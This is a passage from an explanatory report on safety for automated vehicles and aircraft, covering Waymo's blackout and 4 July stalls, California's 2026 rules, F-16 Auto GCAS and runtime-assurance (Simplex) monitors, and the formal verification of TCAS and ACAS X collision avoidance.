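They would still have to decide what a car should do when no answer comes. The Cruise car in 2023 did harm by moving off when it should have stayed still, while Waymo's cars caused problems by remaining stopped in junctions. Smith wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition to set a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop. He says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's automation scale, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than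 level 4, where the system provides its own fallback. A sensible fallback might be to wait a limited time and then pull over at the nearest safe place, though a car already surrounded by traffic may be unable to reach one.

### What Waymo changed and what its critics wanted

Waymo can now mark part of a city as blacked out and send this information to its cars. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the March hearing that the cars then do not need to contact remote staff at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An automatic alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can act sooner.

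These changes should help considerably in another blackout, since they remove the requests that Waymo blames for the backlog. They would help less if something like flooding or a large crowd caused the surge. The cars also now share a new dependence on the blackout marking, so if someone marks the wrong area or the message does not reach the cars, many of them could be too bold or too cautious at once.

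Koopman argued in the Cyprus Mail that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators should require "some sort of proof" that it will handle an earthquake properly. He also suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wanted the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both said companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

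Backup staff would have helped on 20 December if they could have started work quickly. But in an earthquake the mobile network might fail completely, and then extra assistants could not advise a car that needed help. Koopman's demand is broader because a company would have to show that its cars could get out of the way under those conditions too. It is also harder to meet, since nobody can stage a realistic earthquake and a regulator would have to rely on simulations and drills.

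San Francisco asked the Commission to have each company write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult the city about it, test it in exercises and update it as the fleet grew. Waymo told the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules, because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and it had already made improvements. This is a fair defence of how the cars drive, but it does not answer the city's concern about many cars failing together during an emergency.

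### California's new rules

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. It had been drafting them since 2024, partly to implement a state law from that year, so they are not simply a response to the blackout. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several provisions that bear on what happened:

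- Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can declare a closed area, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
- Remote staff must meet standards for qualifications and training.
- Companies must report when their cars become immobilised.
- The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, or where and in what weather it operates, without suspending its permit altogether.

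The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The 30-second rule directly addresses the hotline failure. The two-minute rule may be harder to apply in a similar crisis, because a car in gridlock may be unable to follow an instruction even if the company issues it within two minutes. On 20 December the city sent driverless-car companies two messages telling them to avoid the fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the crews.

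The reporting rule has a larger gap. According to the Assembly committee, a car counts as immobilised only if it stops in an active traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. On 20 December, the cars eventually drove on after more than 96% of the 1,593 long stops, so the DMV would have received at most about 63 reports. The Commission's measure covers stops of two minutes or more, but the city cannot see the details while Waymo keeps them confidential. The DMV reports must at least state whether several of a company's cars were immobilised at the same time, which would help to identify a fleet-wide failure.

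No provision on the DMV's list sets a minimum number of remote staff or requires a disaster drill. However, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies applying for a deployment permit to describe a safety case that covers "operational safety". The DMV could use this requirement to ask what happens when hundreds of cars need help at once, and the protection the rules provide will depend largely on whether it does.

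### The Fourth of July

Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the traffic that followed the Golden Gate Bridge fireworks. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them. One resident spent two hours in traffic. Elsewhere, at least two Waymo cars drove over fireworks that people had lit in the road, and one of the cars caught fire.

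No power cut caused this gridlock, so Waymo's blackout software could not have helped. Its surge alert might not have helped either, because it responds to requests about dark signals. The cars needed to reach a charger before their batteries ran down, and heavy traffic after the fireworks affected many of them at once, just as the dark signals had in December. Unlike the blackout, the fireworks were scheduled, so Waymo could have sent fewer cars to the area or made sure they were well charged.

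The comparison is limited because human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, and Popa's report does not establish how many Waymo cars would have moved on a clear road or whether remote staff were overloaded. Still, the stranding suggests that Waymo had fixed one cause of fleet-wide failure without being ready for others. San Francisco seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. The city now uses geofences to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo's summary of an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*.

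On 14 August 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, which covered a larger service area in Northern and Southern California and a new type of vehicle. The fleet has more than 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo. If Waymo still had 70 remote assistants on duty, each would now cover at least 57 cars instead of about 36. Its software may need less help than in December, but at the March hearing the company would not disclose its ratio of staff to cars or say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

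## Automatic ground collision avoidance: a monitor and a backup controller

A diving fighter jet cannot stop and wait for remote help, as a Waymo car could at a dark traffic signal, and its pilot may be unconscious. The US Air Force therefore equips F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control just before a crash becomes unavoidable, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. Like MCAS, it automatically moves the controls of a piloted aircraft, but it has saved lives. Engineers want to use the same arrangement for driving software and other systems that they cannot fully verify.

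The general technique is runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a filter on the commands of a main controller, which may be a neural network or a person. A simpler component checks during operation whether the commands are still safe, and replaces or changes them if they are not.

### A dive over Arizona

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded cockpit voice warned him about his altitude and then told him to pull up, and his instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft, but he did not respond. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

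A better warning would not have helped an unconscious pilot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 had already received six manual warning systems, and the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Many warnings also came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off.

Auto GCAS repeats the following steps throughout a flight:

1. It checks that the systems it depends on are working.
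2. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now, by rolling to wings level and pulling up at 5 g.
3. It compares that path with stored terrain heights, plus a safety buffer.
4. If the recovery path would touch the buffered terrain, it flies the recovery and notifies the pilot.
5. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

The second step lets pilots fly aggressively. A steep dive towards a mountain does not trigger a recovery as long as one started at that moment would still clear the mountain. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller buffer for low flying, or switch the system off.

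### Why preventing crashes came third

Auto GCAS's developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

Auto GCAS can't prevent collisions while it is off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, or unnecessary recovery, would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Suppose a sensitive version prevents 98% of ground collisions while it is on, but its false alarms lead pilots to switch it off for 30% of their flying. It then prevents about 69% overall. A less sensitive version that prevents 90% and stays on would save more pilots.

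To find out what counts as a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured each recovery by its "time available", which is zero if the aircraft would just scrape the ground, and used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time available than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the automatic recovery is not a nuisance.

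The 1.5 seconds must also allow for every error in the aircraft's position, the terrain heights and the predicted path. The Arizona aircraft lost more than 900 feet a second on average, so 1.5 seconds was roughly 1,350 feet of height.

False alarms matter in a driverless car, as Uber's one-second delay showed, even without a pilot who might switch off the monitor out of annoyance. Braking hard for no reason can cause a rear-end collision.

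### The record

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits automatic ground collision avoidance with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. More than 600 F-16s had the software by 2016, according to Air Combat Command, and the F-35 received it in 2019. The system was still in service in March 2026, when a technician was photographed maintaining its components (Air Education and Training Command, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

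AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain (flying a working aircraft into the ground) and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those, or nearly three-quarters of all F-16 fatalities. This estimate goes further than the record, which counts only saves. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway.

The development tests give some idea of reliability. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says flight testing on an F-16D began in 2009, after many years of research with AFRL and NASA. Air Combat Command reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure by autumn 2010. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports more than 2,000 recoveries for the 2010 project, perhaps because it includes recoveries that pilots started themselves with a related system.

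If future recoveries resemble the tests, 1,670 successes in a row give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 560 will fail. That bound is far above one in a billion, but it is very good for a system that acts when the pilot would otherwise probably die, since a missed recovery leaves the pilot no worse off than having no system. False recoveries need a much stricter limit because they can endanger a flight that was going well and have many more hours in which to occur.

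Engineers have adjusted the system's path predictions and altitude buffers since 2010, partly to reduce nuisance activations, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The squadron that tested the system was still testing fixes for problems found in service when Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on the 2016 save. Neither account includes a nuisance rate. Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98%, so engineers should expect it to miss some collisions.

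### The Simplex design

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which has four main parts. A driverless car could use the same ones.

| Part | On the F-16 | On a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | The pilot | Machine-learned driving software |
| Monitor | Compares a predicted recovery with stored terrain | Compares the stopping distance with the clear road ahead |
| Backup controller | Rolls level and pulls up | Brakes in a straight line |
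| Switching rule | Recover when the predicted path meets the terrain buffer; release when clear | Brake when the clear road is barely long enough; release after stopping |

Engineers can concentrate on verifying the monitor, the backup and the switching rule, which are much simpler than a neural network that drives. They do not have to repeat this work whenever somebody retrains the network.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Even a good backup can be inadequate if the main controller needs it too often. As a rough calculation, suppose the backup fails once in 560 attempts. If the main controller needs it once in 100,000 hours, the two fail together once in 56 million hours. If the main controller needs it every hour, they fail together once in 560 hours.

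The switching rule also needs a condition for handing control back. If the main controller regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may cause the same danger again, and the system can switch rapidly between the two controllers. Auto GCAS therefore keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

Another solution is to blend the pilot's commands with the backup controller's. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this on a modified F-16 called VISTA. Their software, Guardrails, gives the backup a weight between 0 (full pilot control) and 1 (full backup control), which rises as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on g-force, altitude and position, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within them every time. This is impressive for a first trial on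 a full-size aeroplane, but 14 scenarios can reveal only fairly common faults. Blending makes the intervention smoother, but the guarantee still depends on a working backup.

### When the monitor has to switch

A monitor that responds only after a rule is broken will usually act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a crash. Engineers therefore need to distinguish between states in which no rule has been broken and states from which the machine can still avoid breaking one. A state includes everything relevant about the machine, such as its position and speed.

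The constraint set, C, contains every state in which nothing bad has happened yet. The safe set, S, is a smaller set inside C. If the system starts anywhere in S, the backup controller must be able to keep it in S indefinitely, despite any disturbance within stated bounds. The bounds might cover gusts up to a certain strength or brakes somewhat weaker than usual. Mathematicians call a set with this property robustly invariant.

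Delay makes the condition stricter. If the backup needs τ seconds to take effect, the monitor may leave the main controller in charge from a state x(0) only if

x(t) ∈ C for 0 ≤ t ≤ τ, and x(τ) ∈ S,

for every command the main controller could give and every allowed disturbance during that time. In words, the system must come to no harm during the delay and must end it in a state from which the backup can still keep it safe. The delay has to include sensing, computing, the interval between checks and the time the brakes or control surfaces take to respond.

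For a simple machine, engineers can work out S in advance and store it as a formula. For an aircraft there are usually too many combinations of speed, attitude and terrain, so the computer simulates the backup manoeuvre from its present state, as Auto GCAS does. A simulation cannot run forever. Engineers therefore also define a small backup set in which the machine is known to remain safe, such as a parked car or an aeroplane circling at a safe height. The simulated path must avoid harm for T seconds and finish inside that set. Singletary and colleagues combine these requirements in one number:

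safety margin = the smaller of (the smallest margin to any limit during the T seconds) and (the margin inside the backup set at the end).

If the number is negative, the backup can no longer guarantee safety. A longer simulation lets the aircraft fly closer to its limits but makes the prediction less accurate.

### A stopping-distance example

A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows what happens when one of the stated bounds is wrong. The car travels at speed v, the backup takes τ seconds to apply the brakes, and the brakes then slow the car at a rate a. The monitor must switch while the gap to the obstacle is still at least

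vτ + v²/(2a).

At 15 m/s (34 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the car covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 22.5 metres while braking, a total of 30 metres. If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 45 metres and the total becomes 52.5 metres. A monitor set for dry roads therefore switches to the backup controller 22.5 metres too late. The car reaches the obstacle at about 10.6 m/s (24 mph) because the design assumed a dry road, even though the sensors, the brakes and the monitor's arithmetic all worked correctly.

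The 30-metre figure is also correct only if the car holds its speed during the delay. If the driving software accelerated the car at 2 m/s² in that half-second, the car would need 33.4 metres even on a dry road. The formal condition therefore has to allow for every command the main controller could give.

Engineers could use the wet-road distance all the time, but on a dry road the car would then brake 22.5 metres, or 1.5 seconds, earlier than necessary. For a pilot heading towards the ground, the researchers considered a recovery a nuisance if it came more than 1.5 seconds early. The car could instead slow down in rain to about 11 m/s, at which it can stop in 30 metres on the wet road, but the monitor would then depend on another sensor to detect that the road is wet.

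### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The standards body ASTM International publishes F3269, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as its first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. It follows the Simplex design and requires extensive verification of the monitor, the backup controller and the switching logic. This lets developers use a main controller they could not verify to existing certification standards. A second edition also allows for filters that modify commands without switching completely to the backup controller.

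F3269 allows several backup controllers, such as one that avoids the ground and one that avoids a no-fly zone. If the aircraft is about to break both limits at once, the switching logic must choose which controller to use. It can deal with the most serious danger first, as a human pilot would, so the aircraft climbs away from the ground even if that takes it into the no-fly zone. A single backup that accounts for both limits could find a path that stays within them, but it costs more to develop and is harder to verify. Hobbs and colleagues call the best design for multiple backups an open research question, and complying with the standard does not answer it.

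### When the monitor is wrong

A faulty inertial navigation unit might make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. MCAS posed much the same danger. Auto GCAS is required not to start a recovery while a system that supports it has failed. Typical checks for such failures look for missing signals and values outside a reasonable range. These checks will not catch every failure, since most of the false values on the Qantas flight were within range.

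Switching off is sensible on an F-16 because a conscious pilot can still fly it. In a driverless car or pilotless aircraft, the monitor is much of the reason to trust the main controller, so the backup should normally take over if the monitor fails. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, recommend an "eyes closed" strategy for the loss of all sensors. A simple version is to slow down and stop.

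The Simplex condition makes this more practical. If the monitor has let the car continue only while it had a clear path in which to stop, the car can follow the last such path after its sensors fail. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar rule, in which a backup controller that cannot find a new safe path follows the most recent one that passed the check. The rule works well for walls and parked cars, but a pedestrian can step into a path that was clear a second earlier.

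Map errors are harder to deal with because the equipment may show no sign of a fault. If the stored terrain is 450 feet too low, an aircraft descending at 900 feet a second loses half a second of its margin. A larger buffer would protect against this, but it would also cause earlier recoveries and more nuisance activations. Comparing the map with a direct measurement of height above the ground could reveal some errors, if the two do not share a fault.

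Common-cause failures can defeat any monitor, so Bloomfield and colleagues want engineers to check that the monitor and the component it supervises do not depend on the same data. They also advise against using machine learning in the monitor, because it could make the monitor as hard to verify as the component. A monitor that has to recognise unfamiliar images, such as the one for the TaxiNet neural network, may be unable to avoid machine learning.

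### When no safe action exists

Sometimes no backup meets the condition. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow to recover. A wings-level pull-up could make these situations more dangerous, so the pilot has to manage without Auto GCAS.

On a city street, the safe set may be too small to be useful. If a pedestrian could step into the road 5 metres ahead at any moment, a car with the delay and dry-road braking from the example would be guaranteed to stop in time only at 5 m/s (11 mph) or less. To let the car go faster, designers have to assume something about what pedestrians will do, and the guarantee lasts only while that assumption holds. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask at the start of a design whether there is a region that is safe, effective and simple enough to check.

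A system can also leave its safe set because of a disturbance outside the stated bounds, such as ice on the road. The backup controller still needs a response in that case. Hobbs and colleagues mention methods that reduce the damage from an inevitable collision, which Uber's software in Tempe lacked.

### Synergistic Simplex

A backup controller that brakes too readily can make a car nearly useless. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce unnecessary braking without losing the safety guarantee. Their coauthor Lui Sha pioneered the Simplex architecture.

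Their design builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design that protects a car when its machine-learned software misses an obstacle. A separate lidar detector uses conventional geometry, and engineers can prove it will detect any obstacle above a certain height at a given distance. That distance sets the maximum safe speed. If the detector were guaranteed to find an obstacle 30 metres away, the car in the earlier example could drive at up to 15 m/s on a dry road. The detector cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may stop for an obstacle it would have passed safely.

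Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the safety layer and the driving software. The detector can alert the software to an obstacle it has missed, so the software can plan a way around it before the backup controller brakes. The safety layer can also use the software's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores those further away.

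Safety engineers normally forbid a verified component from relying on machine-learned output. Bansal and colleagues allow it only when the output is independent of the function that the safety layer protects. They count lane detection as independent because it neither feeds obstacle detection nor depends on it. They exclude an earlier processing stage that feeds obstacle detection, because a single error there could corrupt both obstacle detection and the safety layer that protects it.

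They tested the lane information in the CARLA driving simulator with a neural network called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, a simple form of fault injection. They ran each design ten times with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with one in a neighbouring lane.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time of completed routes |
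|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | None | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | None | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both safety designs stopped for the obstacle in the car's own lane and did not complete those routes. TransFuser++ cannot accept instructions to replan, so Bansal and colleagues tested the replanning half of the design in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car found a way past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both halves in one system.

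The tests show that lane information can prevent a lot of unnecessary braking. They are weaker evidence of safety, because the guarantee assumes that obstacles are stationary, sensors do not fail and a safe action always exists. The woman in Tempe was walking across the road, so the guarantee would not have covered her. The lidar also took only two measurements a second, which could add up to 7.5 metres to the stopping distance at 15 m/s.

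The independence condition also covers only how information flows through the software. Lane and obstacle detection still use the same cameras and lidar, so glare could cause errors in both. Perception Simplex would still brake for the missed obstacle, but Synergistic Simplex might place it in the wrong lane and fail to brake.

Bansal and colleagues derive the risk when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Suppose a lane error alone causes unsafe behaviour 10% of the time, a missed obstacle without a safety layer causes it 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. The chance of unsafe behaviour when both fail is then 10% with Perception Simplex, about 50% with Synergistic Simplex and 91% with neither. Bansal and colleagues call the increase in overall risk marginal, which may be right if the two failures rarely coincide. They assumed correct lane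 detection in all their experiments, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Checking the whole mission

A command can also be safe for the next few seconds but cause trouble later. A car might drive smoothly into a closed street or take a route that leaves it without enough fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds checks for such problems to the monitor, which predicts several steps ahead before the car carries out a command. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to a collision, enter a restricted area or become unable to complete its route within its fuel budget. A fallback controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

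Tsai and Hariri tested this in a simplified motorway simulator. They injected faulty commands to skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste fuel, and ran each of six designs 108 times. The table shows four of the designs.

| Design | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-area violations | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
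| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Prediction of safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The ordinary Simplex monitor could not detect mission faults because it had no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. The monitor that checked the current state is a more informative comparison. It detected many faults but did not increase the number of completed missions, because it usually acted too late. Prediction also helped when a trained neural network supplied the commands, raising completed missions from 28% to 75% in 36 runs for each design.

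The share of missions completed rose from 52% with a one-step prediction to 72% with four steps, then barely changed with longer predictions. In runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight. This erratic pattern probably reflects a small sample, since all the reported success rates are multiples of one-sixth, which is what six runs per setting would produce.

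The most useful result for Simplex designs is that the fallback activated in all 30 failed missions but did not prevent the failures. In 24 of them, the car also failed the vehicle-safety requirements. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the monitor mostly detects the problem and that the fallback needs to be stronger.

Part of the problem may also be that the mission monitor simulates the proposed command, whereas Auto GCAS simulates the recovery. A command can pass the monitor's test and still take the car to a place where slowing down in its lane will not keep it safe. By the time the monitor rejects the next command, it may be too late for the fallback to work. A longer prediction could give earlier warning, but only checking the fallback would show whether it can still work.

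## Airborne collision avoidance: proofs that depend on what the other aircraft does

Auto GCAS can use stored terrain heights because terrain doesn't move, but another aircraft does, and its pilot and automatic equipment may be choosing a manoeuvre at the same time. Airliners therefore carry collision avoidance systems that coordinate with each other. Researchers have tried for years to prove mathematically that such systems work, and the results depend heavily on what they assume about the other aircraft.

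Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design has a stated property in every situation its model allows. Simulation checks only the encounters that are run, even if there are a million of them. However, a proof does not cover situations outside the model. If the model assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and the real one turns, the proof is still valid but does not apply to that encounter.

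### Choosing up or down

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) came out of a US programme that began in the 1970s after a series of midair collisions. The current version, TCAS II, queries nearby aircraft's transponders (radios that reply automatically) and uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, bearing and altitude.

NTSB investigator Wagner (2026) explains in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that TCAS II has two levels of alert. A traffic advisory warns pilots that another aircraft may be a threat, but they are not allowed to manoeuvre in response to it alone. A resolution advisory is a vertical command, such as "climb" or "descend", and never a command to turn. Airlines train pilots to obey it immediately.

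Two aircraft with TCAS II need opposite commands. The first to select "climb" transmits a message that restricts the other to passing below. If both select the same direction at the same time, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The rule is arbitrary, but both computers apply it the same way, so they spend no time negotiating.

The successor, ACAS X, replaces most of the hand-written rules with a table of scores. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) explains that its designers modelled an encounter as a series of steps in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. They gave a large penalty to a near midair collision (aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and a small penalty to each advisory. A computer then calculated the expected score of every advisory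 in every stored state. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current state, interpolates between stored values and normally issues the advisory with the best score.

Suppose, for illustration, that a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory carries a penalty of 1. If the risk of a near collision without an advisory is 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty for staying silent is 10 points. Commanding a climb that cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000 has an expected penalty of 2 points, 1 for the advisory and 1 for the remaining risk, so ACAS X commands the climb. If the risk without an advisory is only 1 in 20,000, the expected penalty for silence is 0.5 points, and ACAS X stays silent because any advisory would carry at least 1 point. The penalties therefore determine how much risk the system accepts to avoid disturbing the pilot.

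### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic control lapse had put them on conflicting paths. TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend, but the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

The 757's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, according to the accident summary *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*. One Tupolev pilot pointed out that the equipment was indicating a climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

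FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that German investigators found international regulations on responding to TCAS ambiguous, and that regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The Tupolev's crew therefore did not break a clear rule. TCAS coordinates the two aircraft without involving the controller, who can unknowingly issue the opposite instruction. Both TCAS units gave correct instructions, but the system was designed on the assumption that both crews would follow them.

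### Assumptions and guarantees as a contract

An assume-guarantee contract states such a dependence explicitly, in the form "if assumption A holds, the system ensures guarantee G". A simplified contract for the 757 would be "if the other aircraft climbs as commanded, the 757 will miss it by at least 100 feet". Engineers can then check whether something else in the system ensures A.

Two contracts combine easily when only one depends on the other. Suppose a transponder reports altitude to within 100 feet if its altimeter works, and a collision avoidance system keeps aircraft apart if reported altitudes are accurate to within 100 feet. The transponder's guarantee satisfies the collision avoidance system's assumption, so together they keep aircraft apart if the altimeter works. In general, contracts with assumptions A₁ and A₂ and guarantees G₁ and G₂ combine into "if A₁, then G₁ and G₂" whenever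 G₁ implies A₂.

Two aircraft that rely on each other are harder to deal with. Take these contracts:

- If aircraft 2 descends, aircraft 1 climbs.
- If aircraft 1 climbs, aircraft 2 descends.

Both aircraft could fly straight ahead and collide without violating either contract, because neither contract's assumption would be true. Using each contract's guarantee to justify the other's assumption therefore doesn't prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision.

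The usual remedy is to make each guarantee cover slightly more time than the assumption it depends on. Aircraft 1 must follow its rule up to second k + 1 if aircraft 2 has followed its own up to second k, and vice versa. If both also follow their rules unconditionally at second 0, they must both follow them at second 1, second 2, and so on. TCAS provides a starting point because one aircraft selects a direction without waiting for the other.

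This argument fails as soon as one aircraft breaks its rule, since the contract then requires nothing more of the other. Engineers can add weaker guarantees that hold under weaker assumptions. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from their closest approach, and one receives a command to climb at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second). Jeannin and colleagues give the response that ACAS X expects for this command, a delay of up to 5 seconds followed by an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft then gains

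25 × (25 − 5) − 25²/(2 × 8) ≈ 460 feet.

The separation depends on the other aircraft.

| Assumption about the other aircraft | Guaranteed vertical separation |
|---|---|
| Descends with the same response | About 920 feet |
| Stays level | About 460 feet |
| Climbs by no more than 360 feet | About 100 feet |
| Climbs in the same way | None |

In the last row, both aircraft climb, whereas at Überlingen both descended. Here the system needs another guarantee, such as that it will reverse its command if the other aircraft goes the wrong way. ACAS X expects an aircraft to start responding to a reversal after 3 seconds, with an acceleration of a third of gravity. If both aircraft are climbing together and one receives a command to descend at 1,500 feet a minute 12 seconds before they meet, it can open a vertical gap of about 330 feet. With 7 seconds left, the gap is only about 85 feet. Even this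 guarantee assumes that the other crew does not also change direction in those few seconds.

### Silent and faulty aircraft

The assumption can fail even without disobedience, because the other aircraft may lack a working collision avoidance system. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reproduces an FAA list of how TCAS II and ACAS X protect against aircraft with different equipment. If the other aircraft also has one of these systems fully working, the two systems coordinate their commands. If it has only an altitude-reporting transponder, the equipped aircraft still receives commands but has to avoid the collision alone, which resembles the "stays level" row of the table. If the transponder does not report altitude, the equipped aircraft's pilots receive only traffic advisories. The equipment cannot detect an aircraft that transmits nothing, so the pilots must rely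 on a controller or their own eyes.

An aircraft that transmits false data may be more dangerous than one that transmits nothing, because another aircraft's collision avoidance equipment can issue a command based on a false position. ACAS X partly protects against this by checking the satellite-derived positions that other aircraft broadcast against their transponder replies. If the broadcasts seem invalid, it uses the replies instead. However, the altitude in both messages usually comes from the same altimeter, so comparing them would not reveal an altimeter error.

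### Safe regions for ACAS X

To find out when ACAS X's advisories are safe, Jeannin and colleagues worked out, for each one, every position from which obeying it would prevent a near collision. They then checked whether the system's score table issued each advisory only in those positions. They did not verify the table directly because it defines more than 29 million regions between its stored points, too many for their method.

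For a climb command, they started from the slowest climb that still counts as obeying. If the aircraft has vertical speed v and must reach a higher speed u with acceleration a, its height after t seconds is

vt + at²/2 while it is accelerating, and ut − (u − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

The other aircraft is safe if, at every moment, it is more than 500 feet to the side of this path or more than 100 feet below it. A faster climb increases the gap. The full version also accounts for the pilot's delay. Jeannin and colleagues proved the result with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion.

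The researchers then compared the safe regions with the 648 billion states stored in the advisory table of one development version of ACAS X. The comparison took a computer cluster about eight days. They called a state a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition but another advisory would have passed.

In one counterexample, two aircraft were 20 seconds from passing each other. The first was climbing at 1,980 feet a minute, and the second was 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet a minute. Without an advisory, the first would have passed about 560 feet above the second. ACAS X commanded the first aircraft not to climb. If its pilot had levelled off at once and received no further command, the two aircraft would have passed about 30 feet apart vertically. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already fixing it.

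About 15 billion of the 196 billion states with no previous advisory, or nearly 8%, were counterexamples of this kind. These states are not necessarily unsafe, because ACAS X often starts with a mild command and strengthens it later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore used a second condition that allowed one later correction. Between 32 million and 899 million states failed it, depending on the assumed pilot response, which is at most 0.14% of all states. Some of these may also be harmless, because the conditions are stricter than necessary.

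The study is better evidence that the system has problems than that it is safe. It checked the stored points but not the interpolated scores between them. It also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions, and that the other aircraft flew straight at a constant vertical speed. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where the other aircraft makes a coordinated manoeuvre, or where its crew does the opposite of what its advisory instructs, as happened at Überlingen.

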